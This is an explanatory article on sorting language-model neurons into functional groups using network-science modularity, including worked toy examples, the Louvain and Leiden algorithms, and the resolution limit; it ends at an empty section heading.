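# Modularity objectives for splitting neural network activations into functional groups

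## Neurons, activation matrices and functional groups

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks. One of their projects is to sort a network's neurons, the small units that do much of its arithmetic, into groups that each do a recognizable job. Several methods for this come from network science, which has long been used to find communities in social networks. The best-known tool for finding such communities is modularity, a score that compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance. Using modularity on a neural network requires a table of the neurons' activity and a rule for deciding which neurons are alike.

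### Neurons and their activations

A language model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on one token at a time. (The literature also calls the feedforward block an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its classic form, which in slightly different letters reads

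$$\text{FF}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of learned weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies every entry of $x$ by the matching weight in its row, adds up the products, adds its constant and applies $\sigma$. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation:

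$$h_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The neuron also has its own column of $W_2$, which it multiplies by $h_i$ and adds to the block's output. It therefore contributes nothing when $h_i$ is zero and shifts the output far in one fixed direction when $h_i$ is large. Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated variant that multiplies $h_i$ by a second weighted sum, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

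The standard block has $4d$ neurons for an input vector of length $d$, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which is 14,336 per layer, or roughly 459,000 across the model's 32 layers.

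In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of components that could reproduce a model's handling of subject-verb agreement. They found sets about 100 times smaller when they read the activations, before $W_2$ mixes them, than when they read the block's output. They hypothesize that this is because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which would make a single neuron a more natural unit of analysis than a coordinate of the mixed output.

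### Why groups

The usual objection to explaining neurons one at a time is that many are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behavior on both. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers disagree about how common polysemanticity is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shaped contour that both images share. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, in IBTimes UK, reported his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) had one main function and about 7% had two related ones. Neel Nanda, who leads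 interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that a neuron with a readable meaning could still serve another function when it fires together with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

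Grouping neurons can be useful whichever side of this dispute is right. If single neurons mix several functions, a group may identify a function that none of its members identifies alone. Even if each neuron has one clear function, there are hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a behavior can depend on several at once. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that together promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Inspecting any one of them would reveal only part of this mechanism.

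The same case shows why whole layers make poor units. Each of those layers has 14,335 other neurons in its feedforward block, so an account of the full layer would obscure the one that matters here. Using layers as units would also split the group into six parts, because its job is spread across six layers.

### The activation matrix

To see which neurons might belong together, a researcher runs the network on many input samples and records the results in an activation matrix, which has a row for each neuron and a column for each sample. Text complicates this because a neuron has a separate activation at every token, while the matrix holds only one number per neuron for each sample.

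*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages each neuron's activations over all tokens, which lets positive and negative values cancel. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, put all neurons on a common scale and then average the absolute values, so that a strong response counts whatever its sign. Shilov and colleagues use only the last token of each prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and accept that they will miss neurons that were active only earlier in the text.

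A toy case is enough to show what happens next. Take five neurons, a to e, and four prompts, and write 1 where a neuron fires and 0 where it does not. (Real entries are decimals.)

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons a and b look like a pair, and so do c and d. Neuron e is the awkward one.

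### From the matrix to groups

We can turn the activation matrix $A$ into a network of neurons by counting, for each pair, the prompts on which both fire. These counts form the co-activation matrix $C = AA^{\top}$. Multiplying two neurons' rows of $A$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives the count for that pair.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
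| b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| e | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The diagonal holds the number of prompts on which each neuron fires, and grouping methods often drop it. Every other entry becomes the strength of a link between two neurons, so any method that finds communities in a network can find groups of neurons.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) is a recent example, though its units are coordinates of the vector that runs between the blocks rather than feedforward neurons. It records activations at the last token of each of 1,000 text samples and computes correlations between units instead of counts. It then keeps each unit's 20 strongest links and splits the resulting network with Leiden, a fast search algorithm. This gave 6 to 87 groups, depending on the model and layer.

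Converting $A$ to the co-activation matrix $C$ loses information about which prompts two neurons share. Neuron e has a link of strength 2 to both a and c, but it shares prompts 1 and 2 with a and prompts 3 and 4 with c. A single link also doesn't show whether two neurons fire on exactly the same prompts. The pairs a–b and a–e both score 2, although a and b fire on the same prompts and e fires on every prompt. Telling these cases apart requires the diagonal of $C$ (2 for b, 4 for e) or the neurons' other links.

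Co-clustering avoids this loss by working directly on the activation matrix and grouping its rows and columns at the same time. It would look for blocks of ones in the toy table, which has two: neurons a and b with prompts 1 and 2, and neurons c and d with prompts 3 and 4. Yu and colleagues take this approach. Its practical advantage is that each group of neurons comes with a set of texts, which someone can read to guess what the group is for. However, the search is larger because the method has to assign samples to groups as well as neurons.

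Both approaches are based on how neurons behave when the network runs. Older research, surveyed in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019), instead defines a network as modular if its connections are dense within parts and sparse between them. Groups based on connections may not match groups based on behaviour, since neurons in separate parts of the wiring can still respond to the same things.

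Most of these methods return a partition, a division in which every item belongs to exactly one group. Five neurons allow 52 partitions and ten allow 115,975, so a real network has too many to check them all. In the toy case, the serious candidates put e with a and b, put e with c and d, leave e by itself, or put all five in one group. The first two fit the counts equally well because e is as strongly tied to one pair as to the other.

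A partition puts each neuron in exactly one group, so e cannot belong to both, even though that seems the natural answer. Yu and colleagues adopt this rule as an acknowledged simplification, meant to capture each neuron's main function. Shilov and colleagues list it among the limitations of their method because it can separate neurons that work together. Neurons like e also occur in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always on" neurons that ranked among the most influential in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts.

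### Same inputs or same outputs

So far, "alike" has meant that two neurons fire on the same prompts. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call this the upstream reading of "functional" and contrast it with a downstream reading, on which two neurons are alike if they have similar effects on the network's output. The two readings could group neurons differently. For example, two neurons might fire on the same prompts while one raises the probability of a word and the other lowers it, or two neurons might never fire together yet push toward the same answer. In the small networks that Lange and colleagues trained, the groups based on input agreed little with those based on output.

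Grouping by output requires an estimate of how much each neuron affected a particular prediction. This is attribution. Shilov and colleagues use a common recipe, activation times gradient:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left| h_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_i} \right|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to its top choice for the next token, and the gradient is the rate at which $\log p$ changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron has activation 2 and gradient 0.3. Their product is 0.6, so setting the activation to zero should lower $\log p$ by about 0.6, which reduces $p$ to around 55% of its original value. A neuron with a large activation can still score near zero if nothing later in the network is sensitive to it on that prompt.

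The recipe assumes that the effect grows linearly from zero to the actual activation, which it usually does not in a nonlinear network. Integrated Gradients accounts for some of this nonlinearity by averaging the gradient at several points along the way. Arora and colleagues got better results from a single pass of RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed while it computes the gradient, than from Integrated Gradients with ten passes through the network per calculation.

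The matrix can hold attribution scores instead of activations, and this may change which group e belongs to. Suppose that e fires on all four prompts but affects the output only on prompts 1 and 2. The activation matrix doesn't show where e affects the output. In a matrix of attributions, e's row would be 1, 1, 0, 0, and e would join a and b without a tie.

An attribution is an estimate, which ablation tests directly by changing the activations of some neurons, running the network again and comparing the outputs. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* sets the chosen neurons to zero and leaves all others as they are. Arora and colleagues mostly prefer to set each neuron to its average over a dataset, because zeroing, though simpler, can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Zeroing removes a neuron's whole contribution, while substituting the average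 removes only the part specific to the prompt.

One can test a group by ablating it to see whether the behavior breaks, or by ablating everything else to see whether the behavior survives. With RelP, Arora and colleagues needed to keep only about 200 neurons to preserve subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. In the toy case, if {a, b} is a functional group in the downstream sense, switching off both neurons should disturb the model's output on prompts 1 and 2 but not on prompts 3 and 4, where a and b are already inactive. Switching off e is more informative, because the activation matrix gives no way to predict which prompts that will disturb.

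Grouping neurons involves many choices, so two methods will often divide the same neurons differently, and researchers need a measure of how far the results agree. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of items that are grouped together in both partitions or separated in both, then rescales the count so that identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Normalized mutual information measures, from 0 to 1, how much knowing an item's group in one partition tells you about its group in the other. For example, moving e changes the partition {a, b, e} and {c, d} into {a, b} and {c, d, e}. The two partitions agree on six of the ten pairs, but their adjusted Rand index is only 0.17 and their normalized mutual information 0.43. The adjusted Rand index is lower partly because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which normalized mutual information in its usual form does not.

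## How Newman and Girvan defined modularity

The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two partitions agree, but not whether either is good. Modularity scores how well a single partition fits the network it divides. The physicists Newman and Girvan developed it because they had an algorithm that could divide any network into groups, but no rule for when to stop.

### An algorithm without a stopping rule

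Girvan and Newman (2001), in *Community structure in social and biological networks*, looked for the links between communities rather than the links inside them. They defined a link's betweenness as how many of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes run along it. If only a few links join two communities, every shortest path between the communities uses one of those links, which gives them a high betweenness.

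The algorithm removes the link with the highest betweenness, recalculates the betweenness of the remaining links and repeats until no links are left. The recalculation matters because when two links join the same pair of communities, most of the paths may use only one of them. The other link then gets a high score only after the first is removed.

One of the test cases, which has since become standard in the field, was a network of friendships among 34 members of a university karate club. Wayne Zachary recorded the friendships over two years in the early 1970s. During that time the club's administrator and its instructor fell out over fees, and the instructor left to start a new club with about half of the members. The algorithm's first split, based only on the friendships, put 33 of the 34 people in the right faction.

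The algorithm keeps dividing the network after that split. Its full output is a tree with the whole club at the top, the 34 individual members at the bottom and many possible divisions in between. Zachary's records show which level of the tree matches the real factions, but most networks have no such records. The algorithm also produces a tree for a random network, which has no communities.

### Links inside groups, minus chance

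In 2004 Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced modularity as a way to choose the level. For a given partition, let $e_{cc}$ be the share of all links that have both ends in group $c$, and let $a_c$ be the share of all link ends that belong to nodes in group $c$. Then

$$Q = \sum_c \left( e_{cc} - a_c^2 \right)$$

The sum of the $e_{cc}$ is the share of links that fall inside groups. It doesn't work as a score by itself, because putting every node in one group always gives 1, the highest possible value. Subtracting $a_c^2$ for each group corrects for this by removing the share expected by chance. If links were placed at random with respect to the groups, each end of a link would land in group $c$ with probability $a_c$, so both ends would land there with probability $a_c^2$. With every node in one group, the actual and expected shares are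 both 1, so $Q$ is 0.

To use the score, Newman and Girvan calculated $Q$ at each level of the tree, always counting the links of the original network, and looked for peaks. These are some of their results:

| Network | What a link means | Groups | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | Friendship | 2 | about 0.4 |
| 62 dolphins in New Zealand | Frequent association | 2 | 0.38 |
| The same dolphins | Frequent association | 5 | 0.52 |
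| Characters in *Les Misérables* | Appearing in the same scene | 11 | 0.54 |
| 145 physicists | Writing a paper together | 13 | 0.72 |

Newman and Girvan also generated networks with four built-in communities, and $Q$ peaked at around 0.5 when the networks were split into exactly those four. In their experience, networks with strong communities typically have a $Q$ between 0.3 and 0.7.

The karate club shows that the partition with the highest score need not be the one people recognize. Newman and Girvan also tried a version of their algorithm that measures betweenness with random walks instead of shortest paths. It placed all 34 members in the right faction when it split the club in two, but a split into four groups had a higher $Q$. The four groups may be real circles of friends within the factions, but we can't tell from Zachary's record of who joined which club.

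### Where the chance term comes from

Most later work writes modularity as a sum over pairs of nodes:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. The degree $k_i$ is the number of links node $i$ has, and $m$ is the number of links in the network. The sum takes each pair in both orders, so it counts each link twice, and it also pairs every node with itself. Dividing by $2m$, the total number of link ends, turns the count into a share.

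The term $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the number of links expected between $i$ and $j by chance, under a null model that Newman explains in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* (2006). The simplest null model gives every pair of nodes the same chance of a link. But real networks tend to have a few nodes with very many links, and under this model all of those links would look surprising merely because the nodes have so many. Newman therefore requires that each node's expected degree equal its actual degree.

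The formula follows if the two ends of a link also fall independently of each other. The expected number of links between $i$ and $j$ is then a product $f(k_i)f(k_j)$. Its sum over all $j$ must equal $k_i$, so $f(k) = Ck$ for some constant $C$. Its sum over all $i$ and $j$ must equal $2m$, so $C^2(2m)^2 = 2m$ and $C = 1/\sqrt{2m}$. The expected number of links is therefore $k_i k_j/2m$.

The configuration model leads to almost the same formula and is easier to picture. It cuts every link in half, leaving each node $i$ with $k_i$ loose ends, and then joins the loose ends in pairs at random. Every node therefore keeps its degree. Each loose end of $i$ can join any of $2m-1$ others, of which $k_j$ belong to $j$, so the expected number of links between $i$ and $j$ is $k_i k_j/(2m-1)$. The $-1$ is negligible in a large network. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016)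 traces the procedure to the mathematician Béla Bollobás, who called each such pairing a configuration. The random joining can link a node to itself or link two nodes twice, neither of which can happen in a friendship network.

The expected number of links between two nodes grows with both their degrees, so a link between two well-connected nodes adds less to $Q$ than a link between two nodes with few links. If $k_i k_j$ is greater than $2m$, two linked nodes in the same group contribute a negative amount to $Q$. This happens more often with always-on neurons than with other neurons, because they have links to nearly everything.

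### Two triangles

For example, a network of six nodes could consist of two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, joined by a link between nodes 3 and 4. It has $m = 7$ links, so $2m = 14$. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3, and the others have degree 2. The number of links expected by chance is $2 \times 2/14 = 0.29$ between nodes 1 and 2, and $3 \times 3/14 = 0.64$ between nodes 3 and 4.

For calculations by hand, it is quicker to work group by group. Brandes, Delling and colleagues, in *On Modularity Clustering* (2008), use the form

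$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of links inside group $c$ and $d_c$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. If we split the network at the connecting link, each triangle has three inner links and a degree sum of 7. The share of links inside groups is 6/7, and the chance share is $(7/14)^2 + (7/14)^2 = 1/2$.

| Partition | Share of links inside | Chance share | Q |
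|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 6/7 | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} | 5/7 | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each node alone | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |

The table shows the trade-off that Brandes and colleagues describe. Larger groups contain more links, but they also raise the chance share, which is lowest when there are many groups with small degree sums. Brandes and colleagues also prove that $Q$ always lies between −1/2 and 1.

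### Weighted links

A co-activation matrix holds counts or decimals rather than zeros and ones. Newman's *Analysis of weighted networks* (2004) handles such values by treating a link of weight 2 as two parallel links. The formula for $Q$ stays the same, but $A_{ij}$ is now the weight of the link, $k_i$ is the sum of the weights at node $i$, and $m$ is the total weight of all links. *On the Complexity of Newman's Community Finding Approach* (2011) notes that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves $Q$ unchanged. Weights cannot be negative in this version, so correlations need a different treatment.

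We can now score the five toy neurons from the previous section. Without the diagonal, the co-activation matrix has six links of weight 2: a–b, c–d, and one from e to each of the others. The total weight is 12. Neurons a to d have degree 4 and e has degree 8. Grouping e with a and b gives

$$Q = \frac{8}{12} - \left(\frac{16}{24}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{8}{24}\right)^2 = 0.111$$

Grouping e with c and d gives the same score by symmetry. Leaving e by itself gives 0, as does putting all five neurons together. Modularity therefore rules out two of the four candidates but doesn't determine whether e belongs with a and b or with c and d.

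### Splitting by the sign of an eigenvector

Once there is a score, it is natural to skip the removal of links and search directly for the partition that maximizes $Q$. In 2006 Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, turned the search into a problem in linear algebra. The method starts from the modularity matrix $B$, whose entries are the bracketed terms of the pairwise formula:

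$$B_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}$$

To describe a split into two groups, set $s_i = 1$ if node $i$ is in one group and $s_i = -1$ if it is in the other. The product $s_i s_j$ is then 1 for two nodes in the same group and −1 for two nodes in different groups, and modularity becomes

$$Q = \frac{1}{4m}\, s^{\top} B\, s$$

Finding the best list of plus and minus ones is hard, but the problem becomes easy if the entries of $s$ can be any real numbers and only the length of $s$ is fixed. The best $s$ then lies along the leading eigenvector of $B$. (An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue.) Newman's method computes this vector and puts the nodes with positive entries in one group and the rest in the other.

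For the two triangles, the leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 0.73, −0.73, −1, −1), and its signs separate the triangles. Nodes 3 and 4 have smaller entries because each has a link to the other side. Newman takes the size of an entry to measure how strongly the node belongs to its group. In the karate club, the signs reproduce the two factions exactly, and the three largest entries belong to the known ringleaders.

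If $B$ has no positive eigenvalue, no split scores above 0 and the method leaves the network undivided. To get more than two groups, Newman splits each part again and stops when no further split would raise $Q$. Each part gets a modified matrix based on the original degrees, because deleting the links between parts would wrongly change the degrees and therefore the chance term. When Newman applied the method to 1,225 political blogs, it split them into one group that was 97% conservative and another that was 93% liberal, and could not divide either further.

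The sign rule is an approximation because it ignores the sizes of the entries and all the other eigenvectors. Newman improves the result by moving single nodes between groups to increase $Q$. On the karate club network, the combined method reached a $Q$ of 0.419, compared with 0.401 for the method that removes high-betweenness links.

### Why nobody computes the exact maximum

Newman wrote in *Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks* (2004) that checking every partition is feasible only for networks of up to twenty or thirty nodes. Brandes and colleagues proved that maximizing modularity is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently on every network unless P equals NP.

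Their proof starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into a given number of sets with equal sums, which was already known to be hard. For any such list, they show how to build a network in which some partition reaches a certain $Q$ only if the problem has a solution. A fast way to maximize modularity would therefore also solve this problem quickly. According to *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018), even guaranteeing a result within any constant factor of the maximum is NP-hard.

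These results concern the worst case, and quick methods without a guarantee often do well. Newman's fast algorithm starts with every node alone and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union raises $Q$ the most, or lowers it the least. It took 42 minutes on a network of 56,276 physicists, where removing links by betweenness would have taken an estimated three to five years, but it never undoes a merge. On a network of American college football teams, linked by the games they played, it reached a $Q$ of 0.546 and found six groups. Removing links by betweenness had reached 0.601 and found all eleven conferences that organize the games.

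### Louvain

Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, found a search that is faster still and lets nodes change their group. It is now known as the Louvain method, after the authors' university town, and works as follows:

1. Put every node in a group of its own.
2. Take one node and calculate how much $Q$ would change if it joined the group of each of its neighbors. Make the best of these moves if it raises $Q$, and otherwise leave the node where it is. Go through all the nodes in this way, again and again, until no single move raises $Q$.
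3. Shrink each group to a single node. Add up the links between two groups to make one weighted link, and turn the links inside a group into a loop from the new node to itself.
4. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when $Q$ no longer rises.

Step 2 is fast because the gain depends only on the node and the group it would join. For a node $i$ that is currently alone, joining group $C$ changes $Q$ by

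$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,C}}{m} - \frac{k_i\, d_C}{2m^2}$$

where $k_{i,C}$ is the weight of the links from $i$ to members of $C$, and $d_C$ is again the group's degree sum.

Suppose the method visits the nodes of the two triangles in numerical order. Joining node 1 to node 2 raises $Q$ by 0.102, while joining it to node 3 would raise it by only 0.082, so 1 and 2 form a group. Node 3 then joins them, for a gain of 0.163. Moving node 4 into that group would lower $Q$ by 0.071, so it joins node 5 instead, though node 6 would give the same gain. On its turn, node 5 moves to node 6, where the gain is larger because node 6 has a lower degree than node 4. In the next round node 4 joins nodes 5 and 6, and after that no single move raises $Q$. Step 3 collapses each triangle into one node. Merging these two nodes would lower $Q$ from 0.357 to 0, so the search ends.

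Louvain merged the karate club's 34 nodes into six groups and then into four, with a $Q$ of 0.42. It took 152 minutes on a web network of 118 million nodes. In the call records of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company, it found 36 groups with more than 10,000 customers. In all but one of these, over 85% of members spoke the same language, although the method had no information about language.

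The result depends on the order in which the method visits the nodes. Blondel and colleagues saw little effect on $Q$ in preliminary tests, but different orders could produce different groups with similar scores. The method still spread widely. In a retrospective also titled *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) count just over 20,000 citations of the original paper.

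### What Leiden repaired

Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that Louvain can return a group made of pieces with no links between them. Suppose that two clusters of nodes are in one group and only a bridge node links them. Louvain may later move the bridge node to another group where it has more links. Moving any one of the remaining nodes may not raise modularity, so they all stay, and the group is left in two pieces. Once step 3 has shrunk the group to a single node, Louvain cannot split it.

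A disconnected group like this proves that the search has missed the maximum, because Brandes and colleagues showed that a partition with the highest possible $Q$ never contains one. Such groups are also common. When Traag and colleagues ran Louvain repeatedly, starting each run from the previous result, up to 16% of the groups in one network were disconnected. In another, 25% were badly connected, meaning that splitting them further would have raised $Q$. Traag and colleagues warn that researchers often assume the members of a community share a function, but there is little reason to believe this of a badly connected group. A module of neurons found by Louvain could likewise be two unrelated sets that were once connected through another neuron.

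Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a refinement phase before it shrinks the network. It splits each group into single nodes, then merges them again only with members of the same group and only where the connections are strong enough. It chooses randomly among the merges that raise $Q$, favoring larger gains, which lets it explore more partitions. This phase splits a group that has lost its bridge node into two subgroups. These become separate nodes in the smaller network, so later moves can still put them in different groups.

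Traag and colleagues proved that every group Leiden returns is connected. The algorithm also reaches a partition in which moving any subset of a group elsewhere would not improve the objective, but only after repeated runs. Leiden left more badly connected groups than Louvain after one run, and fewer from the second run on.

Leiden is also faster than Louvain, because after its first pass it revisits only nodes whose neighbors have moved. On six real networks, its first run was roughly 2 to 20 times as fast as Louvain's. The gains in $Q$ were small. On a network of 317,080 nodes, the best score was 0.839 with Leiden and 0.826 with Louvain. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the maximum $Q$. Both can also optimize other objectives, such as a version of modularity that multiplies the chance term by a resolution parameter, or the constant Potts model, which replaces the chance term with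 a fixed threshold.

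## Where modularity fails on known networks

Louvain and Leiden both look for the partition with the highest modularity. Researchers have built simple networks on which that partition is wrong, so a better search doesn't help. Most of these networks consist of cliques, groups in which every node is linked to every other, with only a few links between the groups.

### Small groups merge in a large network

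Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007) describes a ring of 30 five-node cliques, each joined to the next by a single link. Any sensible method should return each clique as its own group. Each clique has 10 inner links and the ring adds 30 more, so the network has 330 links, and the degrees of the nodes in each clique add up to 22.

| Partition | Share of links inside | Chance share | Q |
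|---|---|---|---|
| 30 single cliques | 300/330 = 0.909 | 30 × (22/660)² = 0.033 | 0.876 |
| 15 pairs of neighboring cliques | 315/330 = 0.955 | 15 × (44/660)² = 0.067 | 0.888 |

Grouping neighboring cliques in pairs gives a higher $Q$ than keeping each clique separate. Merging two groups raises $Q$ whenever the number of links between them is greater than the number expected by chance, which is $d_1 d_2/2m$ for groups with degree sums $d_1$ and $d_2$. For two neighboring cliques, the expected number is 22 × 22/660, or 0.73, so the single link between them is enough for merging to raise $Q$. It makes no difference how dense the cliques are compared with the connection between them.

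In a ring of $n$ five-node cliques, each joined to the next by a single link, the expected number of links between two neighbors is $22/n$. With 20 cliques it is 1.1, so the cliques stay separate. With more than 22 cliques, neighbors merge, even if the added cliques are on the far side of the ring. This happens because each end of a link can attach anywhere in the null model, so the expected number of links between two particular groups falls as the network grows. Once it is below one, a single link is enough to merge them. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) reports that the merged groups keep growing as the ring does. Groups of three cliques score higher than pairs in rings of more than 66 cliques, and groups of four score higher than groups of three in rings of more than 132.

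This is the resolution limit described by Fortunato and Barthélemy. Two groups with as few outside links as these cliques can merge if each has fewer than roughly $\sqrt{m/2}$ inner links. That threshold is about 13 for the ring, where each clique has 10, and about 700 for a network with a million links. Groups with more links between them can merge at much larger sizes, up to a quarter of the network's links.

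Fortunato and Barthélemy then looked for subgroups in real networks by maximizing modularity again within each group they had found. The nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons, went from 4 groups to 15, and a network of yeast genes went from 9 to 57. All the subgroups had more internal links than expected by chance, so they count as groups by the standard modularity uses, even though the finer partitions had a lower $Q$. But nobody knows the true groups in these networks, and the procedure ignores the links between the original groups. They recommend the procedure as a check rather than as a safe way to find the true groups.

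Not every network has this problem. Good and colleagues spread the weight of the two links leaving each clique evenly over all the other cliques. In a network of 30 cliques, each pair shares a weight of 2/29, or 0.07, far below the 0.73 expected by chance, so merging two cliques never increases modularity. A co-activation matrix that links nearly all neurons to each other may resemble this network more than the ring. Keeping only each neuron's strongest links would make it more like the ring.

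### A dial for the size of groups

A common remedy is to multiply the chance term by a resolution parameter, $\gamma$. Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, derived this objective from the idea that a good partition should gain from links inside groups and lose from missing ones. In the notation used so far, it is

$$Q_\gamma = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} \left( A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right)$$

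Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary modularity. A higher $\gamma$ increases the penalty for grouping two nodes, so the groups become smaller. In the ring of 30 cliques, neighboring cliques merge only if $0.73\gamma < 1$, or $\gamma < 1.36$. Any value from 1.4 to 20 returns the 30 cliques.

The parameter is also useful when a network has more than one correct grouping. Reichardt and Bornholdt built a network of four large groups, each made of four smaller ones. Their method found the four large groups at $\gamma = 1$ and all sixteen smaller ones at $\gamma = 2.2$.

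But raising $\gamma$ only moves the limit. With $\gamma$ at 2, cliques of five nodes merge again once the ring has more than 44 of them. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, showed that the objective always has such a threshold and that there is no known principle for choosing the right $\gamma$ in advance.

Groups of very different sizes are harder still to recover. A low $\gamma$ merges the small groups, while a high $\gamma$ splits the large ones. The split happens because the two halves of a large group have so many link ends that the number of links expected between them by chance, multiplied by $\gamma$, can exceed the actual number. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, tested networks with built-in groups of widely varying sizes. In some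 of these networks, no value of $\gamma$ recovered the groups, even though other methods found them easily.

### A fixed threshold instead of chance

The constant Potts model removes the chance term altogether. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed it several years before Traag helped to develop Leiden. It looks for the partition that maximizes

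$$\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} \left( A_{ij} - \gamma \right) = \sum_c \left( 2L_c - \gamma\, n_c^2 \right)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of nodes in group $c$ and $L_c$ is again the number of links inside it. Here $\gamma$ is a density. Two groups should merge if the share of possible links between them that actually exist is greater than $\gamma$, and stay apart if it is smaller. Neighboring cliques in the ring have one link out of a possible 25, a density of 0.04. They stay apart for any $\gamma$ between 0.04 and 1, whether the ring has 30 cliques or 30 million.

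Traag and colleagues call an objective resolution-limit-free if any groups chosen from a network's best partition remain a best partition when they are cut out as a smaller network, along with the links within and between them. Modularity fails this test on the ring. If we cut out one of the merged pairs of cliques, the smaller network has only 21 links, and we would expect 10.5 of them by chance to run between the two cliques. Only one does, so modularity is now higher when the cliques are separated.

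The constant Potts model is resolution-limit-free because its term for each pair of nodes depends only on that pair and a fixed number. Traag and colleagues proved that any objective built from such local terms has this property, and that few sensible alternatives exist.

Despite the name, a resolution-limit-free method can still merge the cliques, as the constant Potts model does if $\gamma$ is below 0.04, but adding nodes elsewhere won't change whether it merges them. The user still has to choose $\gamma$, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Traag and colleagues tested the model on networks with built-in groups. It did very well when they calculated $\gamma$ from the known densities inside and between the groups, and much worse when they set $\gamma$ to the average density of the whole network. Modularity with a suitable $\gamma$ of its own performed about as well as the constant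 Potts model, and better once the groups became blurred. Traag and colleagues attribute the differences to the choice of $\gamma$ and not to the resolution limit.

A fixed threshold also gives up the correction for degree, so the many links of an always-on neuron count as much as any others.

When the groups are unknown, one can run the search several times at each of many values of $\gamma$ and look for values where the runs agree. *Community detection in networks* (2016), a user guide, describes this approach but warns that it may miss relevant group sizes. Shilov and colleagues ran such a sweep on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

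### High scores on random networks

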